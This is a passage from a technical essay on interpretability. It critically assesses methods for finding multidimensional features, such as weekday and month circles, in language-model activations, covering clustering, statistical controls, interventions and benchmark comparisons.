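In a plane, this is the largest share of the points that fits in one narrow, straight band. A high value means some coordinate of the feature is close to zero most of the time. Engels and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and search for the best direction $v$ and offset $c$ by gradient descent. Because a hard-edged band gives no gradient, they start with blurred edges and sharpen them over 10,000 steps.

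They rank candidates by $(1 - M_\varepsilon) \times S$. For three idealised shapes, the exact values are:

| Shape | $M_{0.1}$ | $S$ (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven equally common points on a regular heptagon | 0.29 | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| Three equally common points on a triangle | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Round Gaussian cloud | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The Gaussian cloud has a better mixture index than the heptagon, so only the separability index can be used to rule it out. That index is biased upwards in small samples because, when few points are spread over 1,600 cells, their coordinates can appear dependent by chance. A Gaussian cloud would score roughly 0.7 bits with 1,000 points and 0.1 bits with 10,000. To compare clusters of different sizes, a researcher should draw the same number of points from each.

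Engels and colleagues grouped GPT-2's SAE latents into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their decoder directions, then ranked the clusters by a score that combines the two indices. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the 20th century 15th and the months 28th. If the score had nothing to do with these circles, all three would land in the top 28 only about once in 50,000 tries. The ranking is still a rough filter. Combining the indices differently moved the months to 105th, and they could not tell whether the other high-scoring clusters were features they had failed to interpret.

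The ranking also uses only two-dimensional projections. For each cluster, it averages the indices over the planes of principal components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, which weakens the signal from a ring that lies in just one of them. It could also miss some higher-dimensional features. For example, suppose three Gaussian coordinates have different variances and their product is always positive. Any two of them are independent, so the plane of any two contains an ordinary Gaussian cloud. But the signs of the first two always determine the sign of the third, and no rotation separates the three into independent parts.

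A Gaussian cloud is always reducible, so a good low-rank Gaussian fit does not show that a cluster is irreducible. A ring of radius one has the same mean and covariance as a round Gaussian with a variance of one half in each direction, so PCA gives both the same spectrum and the same share of variance in the plane. In the invented run, the weekday plane explains 41% of its group's variance, which is evidence only that the group is low-dimensional.

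### Circular reasoning

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, or "double dipping", as using the same data both to choose what to test and to test it. In its example, researchers see no overall change in the firing of a population of neurons, so they split the neurons by baseline activity. The neurons with low baseline activity then appear to have increased their firing, but the split itself can produce this effect.

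A standard test for a difference between clusters can give a false positive when the same data were used to form the clusters. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) drew 100 points from a single Gaussian, clustered them into three groups and tested for a difference between two of the group averages. Over 2,000 repetitions, the test reported a difference far too often. The clustering had put distant points into different groups, so the groups' averages were bound to differ. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) gives a similar example in which k-means, set to find three clusters, cuts one of two true groups in half.

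With subspaces, the procedure can even produce a ring from noise. Suppose the vectors are Gaussian noise with equal variance in 12 dimensions, and k-subspaces has settled on six perpendicular planes. Each vector goes to the plane in which its projection is longest. A group therefore has almost no points near the centre of its own plane, because a vector with a short projection there nearly always has a longer one in another plane. At a distance of $r$ standard deviations from the centre, the density of points is proportional to

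$$e^{-r^2/2}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-r^2/2}\bigr)^{5} ,$$

which is zero at the centre and highest at $r \approx 1.9$. Only 0.4% of the group lies within one standard deviation of the centre, compared with 39% of an uncut Gaussian cloud. The plane explains 41% of the group's variance, exactly as much as the weekday plane in the invented run. This thick ring is irreducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues, since the Gaussian is the only round distribution with independent coordinates. In 500 dimensions the plane would explain only about 1% of the variance and fool nobody, but conditioned activations can have most of their variance in a few directions.

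Conditioning on weekday names guarantees that any cluster found will consist of weekdays. It is also unsurprising that the seven words have different average activations, because the model has to tell them apart. A plot of any seven words, coloured by word, would probably show seven clumps. Better evidence comes from something that was not used to select the data, such as the order of the days, the position of a word that the researcher left off the list, or the effect on the model's output.

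Holding out half the data does not fix the problem. Gao and colleagues also clustered one half of their points, assigned the other half to the resulting clusters, and ran the test on the second half alone. The test still failed because the assignment used the values of the points being tested. Fresh noise sorted into the six planes would likewise form the same six rings.

Their solution is to consider only datasets in which the algorithm would return the same two clusters, and calculate how often the averages would be at least as far apart as in the real data. In one example, the averages were 4 apart and the algorithm would have returned the same clusters at any distance above 2.8, so distances below 2.8 are excluded. The method assumes that the noise has a known variance that is equal in every direction, but activations don't meet this assumption. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under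 Unknown Covariance* finds that estimating the covariance trades protection against false positives for the power to detect real differences. Both papers also test averages, whereas the question here is about planes.

A simpler test is possible for weekdays, because each token's word gives it a label that does not depend on the clustering. A researcher can fix the plane on one set of texts, project the weekday tokens from other texts into it, and group them by word instead of by cluster. Noise in the new texts should not arrange the tokens by day. Gupta and colleagues fitted their weekday plane on 16,879 excerpts and analysed another 32,799 in this way.

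### Calendar order

If the arrangement of the days had nothing to do with the calendar, the correct order would be unlikely to appear by chance. There are $(n-1)!/2$ distinct ways to order $n$ items around a circle, because neither the starting point nor the direction matters. That gives 360 orders for seven days and 19,958,400 for twelve months.

To run the check, a researcher averages the activations for each day and finds the shortest closed tour through the seven averages. Gupta and colleagues did this for every weekday ring they fitted, using distances in the full activation space, and the shortest tour always visited the days in calendar order. Using the full space also means that researchers don't have to choose a plane, so they can't pick one because its plot looks best.

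A 1 in 360 chance that seven words fall in the right cyclic order by luck is not very small if the researcher makes many attempts. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 500 of their GPT-2 clusters by eye. If each had contained seven words with a natural cycle, between one and two would have shown the right order by luck. If each had contained the twelve months, the expected number would have been 0.000025. Few clusters contain words with a natural cycle, so the real number of opportunities was smaller, but each extra plane or layer examined, or extra order accepted, makes a lucky match more likely. Accepting a single swap of neighbours, for example, raises the chance for weekdays from 1 in 360 to 8 in 360. To keep the risk of a false positive below 5% when accepting only the exact order, a researcher can make at most 18 attempts with weekdays, or almost a million with months.

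Passing the test rules out an accidental arrangement, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the circle of months in simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry alone produces circles. The circle survived in embeddings of moderate dimension even when they removed every sentence containing two months, because many other words also vary with the season. Calendar order in a language model could therefore be a trace of word statistics that the model never uses.

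Their theory also predicts that weekdays occupy more than one plane. Their position goes round a circle in the first plane once per cycle, round a circle in a second, perpendicular plane twice, and so on. For many evenly spaced words whose co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the second circle has more than half the radius of the first. For weekdays, the order around the second circle would be Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. A cluster that captured this plane would fail the order test even though it contained real calendar structure. Since the day fixes the position on every circle, the planes are not independent and would be more accurately described as one feature with up to six dimensions.

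### Controls

For activations, the most important control is probably Gaussian data with the same mean, covariance and number of vectors as the real data. The researcher runs the same clustering and tests on this data. Any rings that the algorithm creates from noise will appear here too, and a candidate from the real data has to score clearly better than they do. The control matters less for latents, because clustering decoder directions does not remove points from the middle of the reconstructed activations, where the researcher then looks for shapes.

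On the latent side, a closer equivalent is an SAE with random decoder directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew these directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, then trained the rest of the SAE. In one version the directions stayed fixed, and in another they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. SAEs restricted in ways like these did about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Individually interpretable latents are therefore weak evidence for a cluster. A better test is whether clusters of random directions produce equally convincing shapes.

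Null clusters of latents are easy to make by shuffling the latents into random groups of the same sizes as the real clusters. This doesn't work for conditioned activations, because a random half of the weekday tokens still contains all seven days and still shows the circle. The null has to be another family of words, such as seven first names of similar frequency, put through the same preparation.

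Randomly initialised models show how much structure comes from the input alone. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. In many settings, the latents got interpretability scores similar to those for the trained models. However, they mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while latents in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

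This control is especially useful for activations conditioned on a list of words, because the word itself is certain to affect the activations. A fully random model should still separate the seven weekdays, but in no particular order. One version Heap and colleagues tested keeps the trained embeddings and randomises everything else. If the calendar circle is just as clear in this version, the later layers of the trained model may only be passing it along from the embeddings.

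Repeating the procedure with different random seeds would catch the noise rings, because in noise with equal variance no set of planes is better than another, so each run should find a different one. It would not catch topic or other strong nuisance features, which return every time. Repeating takes little compute for activations, since only the clustering has to be rerun. It matters more for latents, because their directions depend on how the SAE trained, but it requires training new SAEs, each of which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one GPU. If the activation route subtracts an SAE's reconstruction, its results also depend partly on that SAE's training, so it should be repeated with a second SAE as well.

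Testing on held-out text also matters more for clusters of activations than for clusters of decoder directions. Activation clusters are fitted to a particular sample of perhaps 20,000 tokens, while clusters of decoder directions don't depend on which tokens the researcher later projects.

### Levinson's thirteen candidates

Levinson's study of Gemma-2-9B puts many of these checks together. It concerns latents, but most of its design would carry over to activations.

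The study looks for simplices, which are triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. If a model assigns probabilities to three possibilities, such as whether a text is in the first, second or third person, the probabilities add up to one and so define a point in a triangle. The point is at a corner when the model assigns all the probability to one possibility, and inside the triangle when all three remain possible. Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on sequences from five known hidden processes. The method recovered all five, and the clusters explained between 31% and 89% of the variance of the hidden states on held-out data.

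For Gemma, he started from his two k-subspaces runs, which sorted the decoder directions of a layer-20 SAE into 512 and 768 groups. For each group, he rebuilt the activations from its latents alone and trained a small neural network to describe them as mixtures of two to seven corners. He kept 13 groups whose fit stopped improving much beyond a certain number of corners, which was three for 11 groups and four for the other two. Then he shuffled the latents into random groups of the same sizes and applied the same selection. Only three random groups passed, and he used these as the null clusters.

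The main test compares the position in the simplex with the best single latent of the cluster. Levinson took the 50 next tokens whose predicted probabilities varied the most and fitted linear models to predict the log-probability of each, first from the whole set of coordinates and then from each latent by itself. If the latents merely tile the shape, the best one should do as well as the coordinates. He ran the test separately on points near the corners and points in the interior. The percentages below are the share of the 50 tokens for which the coordinates did better:

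| Cluster | Latents | Near corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | – |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | – |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | – |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | – |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.42 |
| Eight other candidates | 4–26 | 0–20% | 0–16% | 0.12–0.36 |
| Three null clusters | 17–51 | 0–22% | 0% | 0.15–0.36 |

Five candidates pass at least one version of the test, two of them pass both, and no null cluster passes either. Levinson treats this as the central result, but three null clusters are too few to support a strong conclusion. If the five passes had fallen at random among the 16 clusters, there would have been a 29% chance that none fell on a null. The nulls are also larger on average, so their best competitor is chosen from more latents, which makes the test harder to pass. The *p*-values, some below $10^{-15}$, treat the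 50 tokens as independent although they all come from the same text samples.

The screening stage is better evidence. If real and random groups had been equally likely to pass it, a result as lopsided as 13 to 3 would occur about 1% of the time. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the two runs of k-subspaces clustered the same latents and may have found some structures twice.

Passing this test also doesn't show that a cluster is *one* feature. Two unrelated one-dimensional features, such as latitude and longitude, would pass because together they predict more than either alone. A stricter test would compare the coordinates with the best pair of latents and add the separability index. Levinson acknowledges a similar worry about cluster 512_181, whose 26 latents may cover several overlapping distinctions.

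Eight candidates qualified for the steering test, which required one language model to label the corners and a second to recognise enough of the labels in real text. Levinson then pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had the second model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's label. All eight candidates had positive scores, but they averaged 0.28 and the nulls averaged 0.26, and one null scored higher than seven of the eight candidates. Each score is the best of nine combinations of method and strength, which would inflate the scores of both real and null clusters.

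Cluster 768_596 has the highest steering score and is the only one of the five passing clusters with a score. Levinson reads its corners as third, first and second person. But at each corner a single latent supplies at least 97% of the cluster's activity, and the published descriptions of these three latents mention code, charities and conversational phrases. The coordinates also do worse in the interior than the best latent. This looks rather like three separate features that activate one at a time, which Engels and colleagues would class as reducible. The clusters that pass in the interior are better candidates for a mixture, but none has a steering score.

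### Interventions on the circle

Weekdays and months allow a cleaner intervention because every question has a correct answer. Engels and colleagues gave their weekday questions, and a similar set about months, to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143.

For each layer, the researchers took the activations on the token for the starting day and reduced them to their top five principal components. They then fitted a linear map from these components to a circle with the days equally spaced. To intervene, they moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions, which removes any other trace of the original day that the model could use. This gave 294 interventions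 for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

The outcome measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. The intervention worked if the difference is negative, and it worked better the more negative the difference is. In the early layers of both models, moving the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

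Engels and colleagues also placed activations at other points inside and outside the circle. In Mistral 7B, the predicted day depended mainly on the angle. However, the angle could select one of seven days even if the points between them had no meaning. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the ring at constant speed at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between.

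The table gives the average logit differences from the earlier comparison in Mistral 7B, in which Engels and colleagues used two planes from layer 8 both there and at layer 6:

| Source of the plane | Layer 8 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the weekday questions | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Cluster of SAE latents | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.58 means the model typically favours the new answer by odds of about 13 to 1, and −2.01 corresponds to about 7 to 1. At layer 6 the plane from the latents still gives 10 to 1. The plane from the activations gives even odds, as expected if the transplanted plane carried no information about the day, since the averaging has already erased the information about the original day.

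Engels and colleagues take this as a hint that the SAE found a truer, or at least more robust, direction for the feature. The result does show that a plane can work very well on the data used to find it and fail two layers away. This is probably because the 49 questions are nearly identical and don't vary enough to separate the weekday plane from other things that vary with the day at layer 8, whereas the SAE was trained on a billion tokens of varied text.

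The comparison leaves open whether clustering latents beats clustering activations, because nobody clustered the activations. The researchers fitted the first plane on very narrow data, using the correct days as labels. The comparison also covers only one feature in one model with one SAE. When they fitted a new plane to the activations at layer 6, it worked slightly better than the plane from the latents, so the first plane had failed to transfer between layers. A plane from clustering weekday tokens across varied text might transfer as well as the SAE's.

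An effective intervention also doesn't show how the model uses the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers instead of rotating the weekday or month around its circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into the activation for an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The addition happens at the last token in layer 18, mostly in 28 neurons that the model also uses for plain arithmetic. At that token, no reliable circle for the answer appears until layers 22 to 25.

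In this model too, Feucht and colleagues recovered the circle on the starting day's own token across layers. It seems to be where the model looks up which day or month the question is about, rather than where it calculates the answer. A plane may not be enough for the later steps. To swap the starting month or day at the last token, they tried subspaces of one to eight dimensions, and eight worked best.

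## What clustering activations has found in real models

As of December 2026, no published study seems to run all three steps together on a language model, though researchers have tried them separately. Bhalla and colleagues, like Dalili and Mahdavi, conditioned so tightly with templates that PCA was enough. Engels and colleagues subtracted a regression's prediction from the activations on their weekday questions and also finished with PCA. When they searched whole models for features they had not thought of, they clustered SAE decoder directions, as did Levinson. Vielhaben and colleagues applied sparse subspace clustering to hidden activations, but in image classifiers.

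Clustering raw activations has a longer history. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman clustered the hidden states of a small recurrent network and found that nouns separated from verbs, although the training data did not label parts of speech. Shafran and colleagues describe studies from 2019 onwards which found that, in transformers such as BERT, the vectors for a word form different regions for its different uses. The post *How are activations in a transformer clustered together* examines a small transformer trained to add four-digit numbers. It collects the nearest neighbours of an activation at each stage of the calculation and uses them to identify where the model selects digits and where it handles the carry.

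More recent work applies clustering to models with billions of parameters. Mixtures of factor analyzers, Exemplar Partitioning and recursive k-means sort activations into regions, while neighbour distance minimisation divides up the dimensions of the activation space. A region can be useful for detecting or changing what a model represents without being a multidimensional feature, so good benchmark results for these methods don't show that they found such features.

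### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran and colleagues obtained their regions from a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. If an activation $x$ belongs to region $k$, the model describes it as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region. The ten columns of $W_k$ are the main directions in which activations vary within it, and $z$ is a list of ten coordinates with a standard Gaussian distribution. The noise $\varepsilon$ is also Gaussian, with the same variances in every region. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ leaves the fit unchanged, so only the subspace they span is meaningful.

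Each region therefore has a Gaussian density, and the density of all activations is a weighted sum of these. The probability that an activation belongs to a region is that region's share of the sum at that point. Unlike in K-subspaces, the fit also depends on how far a point lies from the region's centre within the subspace, so a point can lie exactly in the subspace and still fit badly.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, each with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found starting centres by running k-means on 4 million activations, then used gradient descent to fit each mixture to 100 million activations from general text. The largest mixture for Llama has about 1.4 billion parameters, slightly more than the 131,000-latent SAE they compared it with.

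Starting from k-means probably makes it harder to find a feature like the weekday circle as a whole. Days on opposite sides of the circle may well start in different regions, and training only improves those starting regions. The number of regions also matters. If each day's name occurs 50 times per million tokens, the 100 million training tokens contain 5,000 examples of each. With 32,000 regions, the average region holds 3,125 activations, so each day could fill at least one region by itself. With 1,000 regions, the average is 100,000, so all 35,000 weekday tokens could share a region with other words for time.

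Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a sample of regions and directions. Activations in narrow regions, which represent single words, varied more in syntactic ways, such as punctuation or capital letters, while activations in regions for broad themes varied more in meaning. The labels for directions are less certain than those for regions. Human annotators agreed perfectly on whether 29 regions were broad or narrow, but their average agreement on 58 directions was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

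One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers films and is a plausible place to look for a multidimensional feature. Moving an activation towards the region's centre promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One direction within the region promotes "fantasy" and "RPG", and another promotes "detective" and "spy". Genre could be a single feature with several dimensions, but fantasy and crime could equally be separate features that occur in the same region. The fitted mixture cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because it models each region as a Gaussian, and a Gaussian is always reducible. That would require testing the actual distribution of the coordinates.

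A feature could also extend over several regions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 and asked GPT-5-mini how many of each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36% and all three in 20%. If each neighbour independently had the overall 39% chance of matching, all three would match in only about 6% of cases. Some regions therefore sit in large thematic neighbourhoods, while many others have no related region among their nearest three. One neighbourhood contains regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions.

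However, we can infer little about shape from a shared theme. Seven weekday regions would count as a thematic neighbourhood whether their centres formed a ring or a random scatter. Shafran and colleagues have published all twelve mixtures, so anyone could find the regions for the seven days and check whether the shortest tour through their centres visits the days in order. This test would take very little effort, but it would be less useful for rare features, because the mixture assigns an unusual activation to some existing region even when none fits it well.

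### What the regions can change

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether their method can locate the information that a model uses, with tasks from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Some tasks require changing the continent, country or language that the model associates with a place. The multiple-choice task concerns the position of the right answer. For each task, the method must find a part of the activation such that replacing it with the same part from another prompt changes the model's answer in the intended way.

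The table gives accuracy in percent. DBM and DAS are supervised methods. DBM learns which coordinates of the activation to replace, and DAS learns a subspace.

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
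| | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points, and DBM on five. It also slightly beats DAS on continents. Shafran and colleagues didn't use their large mixtures trained on general text for this comparison. They trained new ones on the benchmark's own training data, with 25 or 50 regions for the geographical tasks and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, and reported the best settings. Because the SAEs were trained on general text, the mixture had the advantage of conditioning. The results are therefore encouraging for clustering activations directly, but less informative about how regions compare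 with SAEs. The mixture was also partly supervised here, since a mask was trained on the correct answers to select the relevant centres and directions.

The earlier experiment that allowed only the centres of regions used these same tasks in Gemma-2-2B. The scores for languages (64%) and countries (59%) held up as well as those for continents, and only the multiple-choice score got much worse. Geography could therefore depend on which region an activation is in, while the position of the answer depends on variation within regions. This makes the multiple-choice variable the better candidate for a multidimensional feature, but it could still be several one-dimensional features, because the mask selects whichever directions help with the task, whether or not they belong together.

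Shafran and colleagues also used the large mixtures for steering. They had the model continue the words "I think that" while they moved its activation part of the way towards a region's centre. GPT-4o-mini then scored the text from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it matched the region's description. The centres' median combined score was roughly twice that of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher in Llama-3.1-8B, except at layer 8. Prompting the model to discuss the concept and ReFT-r1, which trains a steering direction on labelled examples, both worked better than any unsupervised method.

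The absolute scores were low. In a preliminary comparison on 100 regions and latents at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the centres averaged 0.24 and the SAE latents 0.195. Adding the centre to the activation, instead of moving the activation towards it, reduced the centres' average to 0.124. This fits the idea that a centre is a place in activation space rather than a direction. Moving towards a centre also brings in everything the region's members share, including the word and its usual context, so the intervention can work well without isolating a feature. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

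### Whether the interpretability scores are comparable

Shafran and colleagues calculated the interpretability scores mentioned earlier, 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for SAEs, from 50 activations per method. They wrote each reconstruction as a sum of parts, then divided the total length of the parts judged interpretable by the total length of all the parts. A mixture reconstruction has two parts, the centre and the offset from it, while an SAE reconstruction has one for every active latent.

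The judging favoured offsets over latents, because annotators could choose any concept for an offset after seeing the neighbouring examples, while a latent with a poor published description failed even if it had a clear meaning. The centres also had an advantage, because a region's description only has to fit activations that the mixture has already assigned to that region as the best fit.

The way the score weights parts also helps the mixture. Residual-stream activations share a large component, which lengthens every centre in the mixture. An SAE can absorb this component in its constant vector $b$, which the score leaves out. Suppose the shared component has length 3, the specific part of the centre and the offset each have length 1, and all three are at right angles. The centre then has length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, which is 76% of the combined length of the centre and offset. If annotators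 could interpret the centre but not the offset, the activation would still score 0.76. Without the shared component, it would score 0.5.

The gap is wide enough that some of it would probably remain in a fairer test, and two readable parts are easier to work with than dozens of latents. But a description can be easy to read because it leaves a lot out. "The word 'in' in a medical text" may describe a region correctly but omit most of the features active on the token. A better comparison would also have annotators judge groups of latents from neighbouring examples, and would include plain k-means as a baseline.

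### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses a simpler and much cheaper method called leader clustering:

1. Take a sample of activations, subtract a common centre from each and scale the results to length one.
2. Measure the distances between pairs in the sample, and set a threshold at a chosen percentile of these distances.
3. Go through the rest of the activations in order. Add each one to the region of the nearest existing exemplar if it is within the threshold. Otherwise, make it the exemplar of a new region.
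4. Stop when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

The threshold determines the number of regions. Exemplars stay fixed once the algorithm has chosen them. Rumbelow also tried comparing each activation with the running average of a region, but some regions then drifted towards the overall average and came to contain most of the data.

With the threshold at the first percentile, layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B yielded 5,796 regions from 3.6 million tokens. Google trained the comparable Gemma Scope SAE on 4 billion tokens, about 1,100 times as many. Rumbelow cautions that the number of tokens is not a direct measure of computation, but it is a reasonable guide here because running the model takes most of the computation in both cases. A two-billion-parameter model takes roughly two billion multiplications per token. Comparing an activation with 5,796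 exemplars takes 13 million, and a training step for an SAE with 16,384 latents takes about 230 million per token.

Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools". For each concept, the method chooses one region using 144 labelled texts and then has to recognise the concept in 72 new ones. A text's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's average. The result is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance:

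| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 (supervised) | 0.965 |
| Difference of averages, or linear probe (supervised) | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Bag of words (supervised) | 0.931 |
| Asking a language model | 0.921 |
| Best SAE latent, chosen in the same way | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 226 regions | 0.889 |
| SAE latent whose description defines the concept | 0.755 |

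Exemplar Partitioning beats the SAE even though the concepts come from descriptions of SAE latents. But the margin depends on the settings. Rumbelow tried five thresholds, each with averages and with exemplars as detectors, and only five of the ten combinations beat 0.911. A bag-of-words classifier, which sees only which words a text contains, scores almost as high as the best combination, so much of the benchmark seems to depend on vocabulary. With only 226 regions, the method scores 0.889 on 500 concepts, so a good score doesn't require a separate region for each concept.

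More importantly, this test measures only how closely a token's activation points in the direction of the region's average. It ignores how activations vary inside the region, so it couldn't reveal a multidimensional feature.

The regions also depend on the order of the data. Rumbelow built partitions of layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B from five different orderings and paired up their regions by the cosine similarity of their averages. Regions with many members that point in similar directions were the most reproducible. If region $i$ has $n_i$ members and the average of their unit vectors has length $c_i$, the statistic

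$$D_i = \log_{10}(n_i c_i^2)$$

had a rank correlation of about 0.68 with stability. The fifth of regions with the highest $D_i$ had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 to their counterparts, and the lowest fifth had 0.59 to 0.62. A researcher can therefore discard the least stable regions without running the procedure again. But a cosine of 0.8 is still an angle of 37 degrees, so even the stable regions move noticeably.

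### Finer regions give combinations of features

Rumbelow's experiment with colours shows what happens when regions get smaller. The prompts have the form "40 (blue) red", with a number, a colour in brackets and a different colour at the end. There are 50 prompts for each of the six ordered pairs of red, blue and yellow. Rumbelow took the activations on the last token at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and varied the threshold. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the regions match a given grouping, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match:

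| Percentile | Regions | Match with final colour | Match with colour pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

At first there is one region for each final colour. Smaller regions separate the pairs from each other, and still smaller ones divide each pair. No region ever contains all the prompts with blue in brackets. In a second version, where yellow appears only in brackets, yellow never has its own region, but it does split the regions for red and blue in two.

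We would expect this if activations are sums of features and the final colour is the strongest one. A partition needs 30 regions to separate every combination of three colours, two languages and five grammatical roles, while ten directions would be enough for a sum.

An activation's distances to the regions still contain some information about the weaker feature. With three regions, the nearest one always corresponded to the final colour and the second-nearest to the colour in brackets. But the method does not break activations down into features, as Rumbelow says explicitly.

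Other results also suggest that the regions keep much of the information in the activations but don't separate it cleanly. At layer 12, linear classifiers given only how often a text's tokens fell into each of 20,295 regions reached 90.5% of the accuracy of classifiers given the full activations. Editing worked much less well. On RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity while preserving the others, a partition into 203 regions scored only 0.05 to 0.06 for changing the intended attribute.

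Conditioning makes the method more selective. Another of Rumbelow's experiments shows this with 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow collected activations from only two fixed formatting tokens at the start of each reply and looked for regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the original. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among the four vocabulary items most similar to its average activation, though Rumbelow used the known word to recognise the right region. When Rumbelow considered only the two regions with the largest excess of fine-tuned activations, the number fell to 13.

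A hidden word can stand out from everything else in the activation when the position is fixed and the original model is used as a comparison. The result is still a single value, such as "moon". Each model has only one secret, and a ring or plane of secrets could form only from several different ones.

### Recursive k-means

The k-means experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 64 groups and repeatedly split them until there were 2,048. The results were very easy to interpret. The researcher took a random million of the activations, subtracted their average, scaled them to length one and learned the groups from them, then assigned the remaining activations to those groups. The first 64 groups already included verbs, adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. The noun group split into physical things and social or abstract things, but other splits were less meaningful. For example,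 one split of the verbs left forms of "to be" on both sides.

To measure readability, the researcher gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single group and the other from 20 different groups, and asked it which was which. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% when the same test used the latents of a 65,536-latent SAE instead of groups.

The researcher's explanation is that the snippets were the 20 best examples available, and the groups had far more examples to choose from than the SAE latents did. With 64 groups, each group had about 161,000 candidates, so the best 20 were the top 0.01%. Each SAE latent had about 39 candidates, so the best 20 were about half of them, including many weak activations that are often hard to interpret. With 2,048 groups, each group would still have about 5,000 candidates, and the best 20 would be the top 0.4%. The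 comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method finds more coherent concepts. Taking snippets from the same percentile range for both methods would be fairer.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence for features. A group that contains only the word "in" is easy to tell from a mixture of 20 groups, but the word's identity alone would be enough to produce that group. Heap and colleagues found that SAE latents in randomised models also respond to specific tokens, so clusters in such a model might well pass the test too. The researcher had not yet tried randomised models or different random seeds.

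The researcher also replaced the last activation of a prompt with one pointing towards a group's centre. After a line of Java code ending in "import java", the centre of a group for the package name "org" made the model continue with "org" packages. The centre of a group for full stops made it start a new sentence in the middle of another. These two examples show that a centre can stand in for a token, but not which part of the centre causes the effect.

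Several of the 2,048 groups contain the word "in", with separate groups for its use after verbs, in medical contexts and at the start of sentences. As in the colour experiment, the groups correspond to combinations, here of a word and a context. Repeated splitting is especially unsuited to finding circles. If all seven days of the week start in one group, the first split could separate Monday to Thursday from Friday to Sunday. Later splits can't rejoin them, so someone would have to notice that the separate branches form a ring.

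### Grouping dimensions instead of activations

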